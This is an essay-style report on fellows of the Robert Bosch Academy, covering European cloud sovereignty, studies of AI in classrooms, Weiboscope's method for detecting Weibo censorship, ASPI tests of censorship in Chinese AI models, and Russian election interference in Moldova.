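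Public money alone won't be enough. Gaia-X had political backing and still produced no major cloud provider. A new provider also needs customers, and governments could be the first. Clingendael's *From Common Worries to Digital Commons* (2026) recommends changing procurement rules as part of a move to clouds that Europeans control. It warns that the "sovereign" services American providers now offer do not solve the main worries about confidentiality and continuity of service.

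Mulligan also demands that digital technology serve the public interest. If Europe replaced three American cloud companies with three European ones, it would depend less on Washington, but its users would have no more say over their data. Her co-author Hullin, writing alone in *Building Europe's technological sovereignty* (2026), likewise argues that the June package should not be judged by whether Europe catches up with the American or Chinese approach.

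### Rascoff on AI in classrooms

Schools face a smaller version of this choice. They can buy what technology companies sell or help to shape it, and Matthew Rascoff, Stanford University's vice provost for digital education, has argued that they should help to shape it. He was a Richard von Weizsäcker Fellow in 2025, according to Stanford Data Science's *Matthew Rascoff*. His residency began in March, but the Academy's pages give different end months, July and August.

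Rascoff does not expect a sudden revolution. In August 2024 he placed himself "strongly in the iterative camp" in Stanford Digital Education's *How generative AI will (and won't!) transform postsecondary education*, meaning that AI mostly did familiar things faster or better. Rascoff (2025), in *Educational AI with 'humanity in the loop'*, a speech at the United Nations, divided educational AI into three kinds:

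| Kind | How it works | Rascoff's example |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | A tool helps one learner | Ello listens to a child reading and corrects errors |
| Many-to-one | A tool analyses a class's work for its teacher | M-Powering Teachers gives feedback on class discussions |
| Many-to-many | A tool helps large groups to work together | None in education yet |

He worries most about one-to-one tools, which suit companies that sell to individuals but, in his view, can isolate students and make their work more alike. Many students think by writing, so if AI writes for them, they lose the thinking too. Teachers at his business school can no longer ban AI for work done at home, and he feared this would push students to use it even where it didn't help them.

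In March 2025 he told the podcast EdTech Insiders that essays written with AI in his course clustered around a B plus, with fewer bad ones and fewer outstanding ones. He had no comparison group, and the students who used AI may have differed from the rest. Still, AEI's *AI poses opportunities, risks for higher education* describes a business school study with the same pattern, in which weaker students improved and stronger ones got worse.

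Rascoff is more hopeful about tools for teachers. He cites a randomised trial in which M-Powering Teachers increased instructors' uptake of students' contributions by 13 percent. He also hopes that AI can replace multiple-choice tests with open questions, because it can read a pupil's working and show the teacher where the pupil went wrong. He likes the use of AI for translation too. The course provider Coursera told his class that translating a course now costs hundreds instead of thousands. His main worry about fairness is that if families buy the best tools themselves, "the rich get educationally richer".

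In his 2024 op-ed *How to make AI work for higher education*, Rascoff proposed testing AI products roughly as the United States tests medicines, first on small groups and then on larger ones. His proposal resembles Crawford's demand for trials before release. Rascoff had seen universities spend tens of millions of dollars on campus-wide AI tools without a pilot. A randomised trial in a large online programming course at Stanford had also found that access to GPT-4 reduced engagement.

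He does not always meet this standard himself. At the United Nations he said researchers had found that Replika, an AI companion, lowered suicide rates among its users. The study he appears to have meant surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and 3 percent said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. The study had no control group and did not measure suicide rates.

### Two studies of learning with AI

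The notes to Rascoff's podcast episode with the Academy link to a report on an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that is directly relevant to his worry about writing. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann, Yuan and colleagues (2025) asked 54 adults from universities around Boston to write short essays in three sessions. Eighteen used ChatGPT, 18 used a search engine and 18 used neither. Sensors on the scalp recorded their brain activity. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users had trouble quoting from the essay they had just written, compared with two in each of the other groups. The ChatGPT users' essays on the same topic were also very similar. Measured connectivity between brain regions was up to 55 percent lower with ChatGPT than without any tool.

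The study supports Rascoff on two points. People who let a chatbot write remembered little of the result, and they produced similar texts. The study does not show that ChatGPT damages the brain, because less brain activity is expected when a tool does part of the work. It also does not show that the participants learned less, because nobody tested their knowledge or writing skill later. In a fourth session, 18 participants switched conditions, and those who gave up ChatGPT showed weaker brain connectivity than people who had written unaided from the start. That comparison included nine people in each group, none of them schoolchildren.

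A trial in a Turkish high school is better evidence about schools. In *Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani, Sungu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned classes with nearly 1,000 pupils to three ways of practising mathematics. One group had only books and notes. A second had a plain chatbot running GPT-4, and a third had a tutor built on the same model, with teachers' hints and an instruction not to give away the answer. All three groups then took an exam without help.

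| Group | Practice score, compared with books only | Exam score, compared with books only |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor with hints | 127% higher | no significant difference |

As Rascoff feared, pupils with the plain chatbot got more problems right while they had it but fewer after it was taken away. The tutor avoided this harm, but although pupils did better in practice, they learned no more than with their books. A school that judged either product by homework would have considered it very successful.

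The trial covered one subject at one school over four sessions, so it can't show what a year of use would do, or whether the result holds for essays or younger children. GPT-4 also got many problems wrong that current models would get right. Better models could make better tutors, but they also give pupils a more reliable way to skip the work.

A smaller British trial had more encouraging results. *AI Tutoring Can Safely and Effectively Support Students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the mathematics platform Eedi, describes a trial with 165 pupils at five secondary schools. An AI model drafted each message to a pupil, and a human tutor checked it before sending. Pupils tutored this way then solved 66.2 percent of new problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7 percent for those with a human tutor alone. The companies were testing their own product, and a school that gave pupils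 the model without the tutor might not get the same result.

Rascoff's comparison with medicines is hard to put into practice because AI models, unlike drugs, can be replaced before a trial's results are published. The Turkish experiment took place in autumn 2023 and appeared in a journal in June 2025, by which time newer models had replaced the one it tested. Schools can't wait for the results of each trial, since 65 percent of students in Germany use AI for school, according to Philea (2026), an association of European foundations. They could instead test features that outlast any one model, such as whether a tutor withholds the answer or whether a teacher sees the pupil's working, and judge them by an exam that pupils take without the tool.

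## King-wa Fu and others on information control and rivalry between states

King-wa Fu studies information control, the ways governments limit what information people can publish and find, mainly in China. He is a professor of journalism at the University of Hong Kong and a former newspaper journalist. He was a Richard von Weizsäcker Fellow in 2023, from April to September according to the Robert Bosch Academy's *King-wa Fu* (2023), or from May to August according to an older profile from the Robert Bosch Academy (2023).

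### How Weiboscope finds deleted posts

Fu runs Weiboscope, a project that records what disappears from Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter. The company behind it, Sina, must censor its own users to keep its licence. Fu, Chan and Chau (2013), in *Assessing Censorship on Microblogs in China*, describe how the system worked:

1. The team searched Weibo region by region for users with at least 1,000 followers and found about 350,000. The threshold kept out most spam accounts.
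2. A program downloaded these users' posts through an interface that Sina offered to outside software, and saved a copy.
3. The program then came back for a new copy. Sina limited the number of requests per hour, so the team checked a handful of media researchers every three minutes, about 5,000 dissident writers, journalists and scholars every six hours, and some 38,000 verified users with large followings once a day.
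4. If a post was missing from the new copy, the program asked Sina for that post again.
5. The answer "permission denied" meant that the post still existed but other users could not see it. Authors had no setting that did this, so the team counted the post as censored. The answer "weibo does not exist" could mean that either the author or the censor had deleted it, and the team left those posts out.

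Sina never explained the two messages. The team worked out their meaning by testing them on posts whose fate it already knew.

One case shows how easily Weiboscope could miss a post. On 2 May 2012 a well-known scholar commented on Chen Guangcheng, a blind activist who had sought protection at the US embassy in Beijing. The post went up at 18:46, Weiboscope saved it at 19:41, and reposts collapsed soon after 20:07. By then more than 6,000 people had reposted it. Weiboscope visited this account once a day and would have missed the post if it had visited an hour later.

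The University of Hong Kong's *Open Weiboscope Data Access* lists 226.8 million Weibo posts for 2012, of which 10.9 million were deleted. Only the 86,083 marked "permission denied" count as censored, which is fewer than one in a hundred of the deleted posts. Nobody outside Sina knows how many of the others a censor removed, so the censorship totals are a minimum.

For the 2013 study, the team took 17,594 censored posts from the first half of 2012 and paired nearly all of them with two uncensored posts by the same author. Censors watch some people more closely than others, so comparing different authors would have mixed the effect of the topic with that of the author. Chen Guangcheng's name appeared about 47 times as often in the censored posts as in the uncensored ones. Other words associated with censorship concerned the fall of the politician Bo Xilai, officials' assets and pensions. Users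 had invented code words, some of which were censored less often than the plain terms. "Tomato", for example, stood for the city of Chongqing, because the Chinese word sounds like "western red city".

The team also studied the effect of a March 2012 rule requiring users to register under their real names. Of 166,725 people who had posted in the 99 days before the rule took effect, 34 percent posted nothing in the 99 days after. Those who stopped posting had written more about politics than similar users who continued, although "Valentine's Day" and the English word "bed" were also among their most typical terms. Fu and colleagues rightly call this result preliminary. Bo Xilai lost his post the day before the rule took effect, which probably led to additional censorship, and some users may have opened new accounts.

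### What Germany needs to know about China

During his fellowship, Fu wrote about a practical consequence of censorship. Germany had just published a China strategy built on de-risking, which means reducing dependence on China without ending trade with it. In *Germany's De-risking Strategy from China and the Role of Information Transparency*, Fu (2023) objected that a government can't reduce a risk sensibly until it knows how large the risk is, and that without good information it can't tell a real threat from hype.

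Information about China was becoming scarcer. China's statistics office had stopped publishing youth unemployment figures when many graduates could not find work. A new anti-espionage law covered any documents related to "national security and interests" without defining those words, and foreign firms did not know whether they could still share data with their own offices abroad. In March 2023 the Chinese government removed the principle that openness was the norm from its working rules. Fu also blamed Germany, where the media concentrated on the economy and often used stereotypes, partly because Chinese authorities made reporting from inside the country so difficult. His German friends who knew China well found that others saw them as either a "panda-hugger" or a "China-beater".

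Fu described a cycle in which secrecy distorts foreign views of China, creating mistrust that leads to more secrecy. He wanted Germany to break the cycle by agreeing on principles with Beijing, starting with transparency. He also wanted the two countries' scholars, journalists, companies, think tanks and civil society to talk directly, without fear of the consequences.

Beijing would have to agree, though, and Fu's own evidence suggests that it won't. He mentions that the World Health Organization was still asking China for data on the origins of COVID-19 after three years of the pandemic. Germany also doesn't need Chinese openness to act. A car maker that buys a part from only one Chinese supplier can see its dependence in its own accounts, and if it can't estimate the danger of losing that supplier, that is a reason to find a second one.

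Fu replies in part that change will be slow and that Germany's long economic relationship with China puts it in a better position to try than most Western countries. A better defence is that diversification costs money, and a government that can't rank its risks will spend some of that money in the wrong places. Exchange between scholars and journalists is his most useful proposal, because it can begin without Beijing adopting a new policy of openness. But the anti-espionage law makes such exchange dangerous for the Chinese participants, and Germany cannot protect them.

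### AI in Chinese censorship

Since Fu wrote, AI has taken over much of the censors' work, and chatbots are now censored too. Under a Chinese national standard from 2025, developers must test a model on at least 2,000 questions. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the forbidden questions and fewer than 5 percent of the harmless ones. An accompanying test set lists "How to plan a peaceful demonstration?" as a violation of socialist values.

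In *The party's AI*, a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) tested whether models also censor pictures. They collected 160 images on twelve sensitive topics, such as the 1989 Tiananmen massacre, and 40 control images. They asked four Chinese and two American models to describe each image and explain its significance in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and ran every test three times. They tested two of the Chinese models, Qwen and GLM, through both Asian and American hosting services, which made eight configurations in all.

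| Model and host | Sensitive images it answered |
|---|---|
| Qwen, through Alibaba's international service | under 30% |
| Qwen, through an American host | 98% in English, 80% in simplified and 65% in traditional Chinese |
| GLM, through Z.AI in Singapore | none on party leaders or Uyghur protests; under 30% on five other topics |
| GLM, through an American host | nearly all |
| Ernie, DeepSeek, ChatGPT and Gemini | nearly all |

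Much of the censorship therefore happens in filters that the hosting company puts around the model. Alibaba's filter was crude enough to block some control pictures of protests elsewhere, including Black Lives Matter demonstrations. Qwen's refusals on American servers probably come from its training, because the model itself produced them.

Refusals are also the easiest kind of censorship to notice. Ernie answered nearly everything, but its answers differed by language. For a photograph of a London protest by Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, the English answer mentioned the group's persecution, while the simplified Chinese answer included a warning to resist "cults".

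The test may overstate how often ordinary users see answers that reflect Chinese rules, because the researchers told each model its name and developer, which they say encouraged such answers. Omissions can also have causes other than censorship. ChatGPT did not name the former Chinese president Hu Jintao in his portrait, which Ryan and colleagues attributed to OpenAI's privacy policy. They could not tell whether DeepSeek's vague answers came from censorship or from a small model's lack of knowledge.

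AI can find and delete banned material on platforms within seconds, but companies still need people. The ASPI team read more than 100 Chinese job advertisements for content reviewers and concluded that software lacked the reviewers' cultural and political judgement. In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment essay, the Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator Nathan Law attributes this to what scholars call the "authoritarian data problem". The more a state represses speech, the fewer examples of dissent it has for training its software. Posts from foreign platforms help only a little, because people in China use code words that rarely appear on those platforms.

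Law finds this hopeful because, he argues, a machine cannot recognise an idea that is new to it. In 2022, for instance, protesters against COVID-19 restrictions held up blank sheets of paper. His argument is sound for filters that learn from lists of banned examples, but weaker for large language models, which can often work out a new pun from its context. ASPI expects the need for human reviewers to shrink. Law is also writing partly to encourage other activists.

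AI also makes Fu's kind of research harder. Weiboscope needs copies of a page from before and after a deletion, so if a filter stops a post before anyone can see it, there is no earlier copy to save. Law reports that in September 2025 a user joked to a colleague on the messaging app WeChat about Xi Jinping's recent remarks on immortality, and the message never arrived.

### Gavrilița and Golubeva on Russian interference

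China's censors mostly keep information from people at home, whereas Russia's campaigns abroad use false information and money. Natalia Gavrilița, Moldova's prime minister from August 2021 to February 2023, discussed the Russian campaigns on the Academy's podcast shortly before Germany's federal election in 2025. According to the Academy's summary, she said democracy takes constant work and people must fight for it.

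In *Moldova's Strategic Importance to Europe*, an essay written before the country's presidential election and EU referendum of October 2024, Gavrilița (2024) described false stories about the EU and NATO, covert funding for several candidates at once, and bank cards that Moldovan priests received on a trip to Moscow. Moldova's security services estimated that Russia had spent more than $55 million on the local elections of 2023. By comparison, oligarchs with Russian backing spent about €130,000 on sponsored social media posts in three months of 2024, so advertising was probably a small part of the effort. Gavrilița wanted platforms to remove malicious accounts faster and urged Moldovans abroad to vote.

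Marija Golubeva, the former Latvian interior minister now in residence, is studying how Europe can deter and withstand hybrid attacks, which combine sabotage, disinformation and other pressure short of war. According to the Robert Bosch Academy's *Marija Golubeva*, she hypothesises that attacks since 2022 on infrastructure, energy supplies and the EU's political identity form one coordinated strategy against the EU itself. She plans to simulate such an attack on Germany and other member states, and to recommend a joint European response instead of separate national ones.

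To prove coordination, she would need evidence of common orders or timing, because many separate operations by Russian agencies could produce the same list of attacks as a coordinated campaign. A joint response is easier to justify, since a cable between two countries needs protection whether or not the attacks on it are coordinated.

Golubeva also argues, in the Robert Bosch Academy's *How to navigate the space between a rock and a hard place*, that disinformation campaigns target "not information, but behavior". In the first minutes after an explosion or an airport closure, before officials have said what happened, fake sites and bots flood the internet with manipulated stories. In her view, the campaigns aim to weaken trust in governments, and it matters little whether anyone believes a particular story.

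### How much such campaigns change votes

The best-known Russian campaign seems to have changed few votes. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, linked surveys of 1,496 American Twitter users to the posts in their feeds before the 2016 election. One percent of the users accounted for 70 percent of the exposure to Russian accounts. Strong Republicans, most of whom needed no persuading, saw about nine times as many of these posts as Democrats or independents. In the month before the election, the average user could see four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media. The researchers found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in attitudes or votes. They studied only Twitter and did not examine, for example, the leaking of stolen emails.

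Russian television had a larger effect in Ukraine. In *Electoral Effects of Biased Media*, Peisakhin and Rozenas (2018) studied the 2014 elections, using the fact that only some places could receive Russian analogue television. According to the abstract of their *Replication Data*, Russian television substantially raised the vote for pro-Russian parties, more by persuading people than by changing who turned out. In the Benton Institute's *When does Russian propaganda work — and when does it backfire?*, the two researchers explain that the message persuaded viewers who already leaned towards Russia but pushed opponents further away. This polarisation supports part of Golubeva's concern, and a study of votes alone would miss it.

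Moldova resembles Ukraine in 2014 more than it does the United States, because many voters speak Russian and follow Russian-language media. According to EDMO's *What You Need to Know About the Election in Moldova*, Russia invested an estimated €100 million before the parliamentary election of September 2025, and over 130,000 Moldovans were paid through an app to take part in anti-EU activities. The campaign also used AI-generated deepfakes. The pro-European governing party still won 55 of 101 seats, six fewer than before.

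Two political scientists surveyed 739 Moldovans online in the week before that vote. *Despite Russian meddling, Moldova’s pro-Europe party wins a majority* (Good Authority, 2025) reports that among people over 40, frequent users of TikTok, Telegram or the Russian network VKontakte were more likely to choose pro-Russian parties. Among younger people, social media use made little difference. The survey can't separate cause from effect, since people who already favour Russia may choose VKontakte for that reason. Gavrilița's appeal to Moldovans abroad looks well judged, as the governing party won 79 percent of their roughly 278,000 votes, compared with 43 percent of votes inside the country.

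The studies suggest that propaganda sways voters mainly when they are already sympathetic and see a lot of it, as in parts of Ukraine. A government with limited money should therefore probably prioritize stopping illegal payments. The Foreign Policy Centre's *A Vote at the Fault Line of Europe* (2026) supports this priority because it attributes the success of online operations in Moldova to covert money, proxy candidates and older political divisions.

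### Applebaum and Krastev on Europe's technology gap

The historian Anne Applebaum, a guest on the Academy's first episode of *The Next Question* in 2026, named the "technology gap" as one of Europe's three main problems. She wants Europe to have its own AI, social media and defence technology, because these determine how people get information and understand reality. In her view, today's platforms favour extremism and amplify anyone who can gather followers, such as Elon Musk. ASPI's tests support her general point that a model's origin can affect what its users learn, though a European owner would not make a model neutral.

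The political scientist Ivan Krastev, a fellow, agreed that the gap was dramatic but doubted that Europe could close it by building a better AI than the Americans, because the first company has such a strong advantage. Europe might compete in less obvious ways. If AI replaces much human work, he said, every society will have to ask whether its people know what to do with their time, and he seemed to think Europeans would cope better than Americans or Chinese. The progress of Qwen and DeepSeek is evidence against his first argument, because their makers also started behind the American leaders. But they had a huge home market and a supportive state, while Europe's market is still divided.

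Technology takes up only a few minutes of the conversation, and neither speaker says which AI systems Europe should build first. They spend more time on who could act. Applebaum wants groups of willing states to move ahead without unanimity on technology and the common capital markets that would help pay for it. Krastev does not expect the EU to survive in its present form, and he thinks the deepest divisions are within member states. With elections due in France, Italy, Spain and Poland, he told her, such a coalition cannot work if "after every election one of the willing becomes reluctant".
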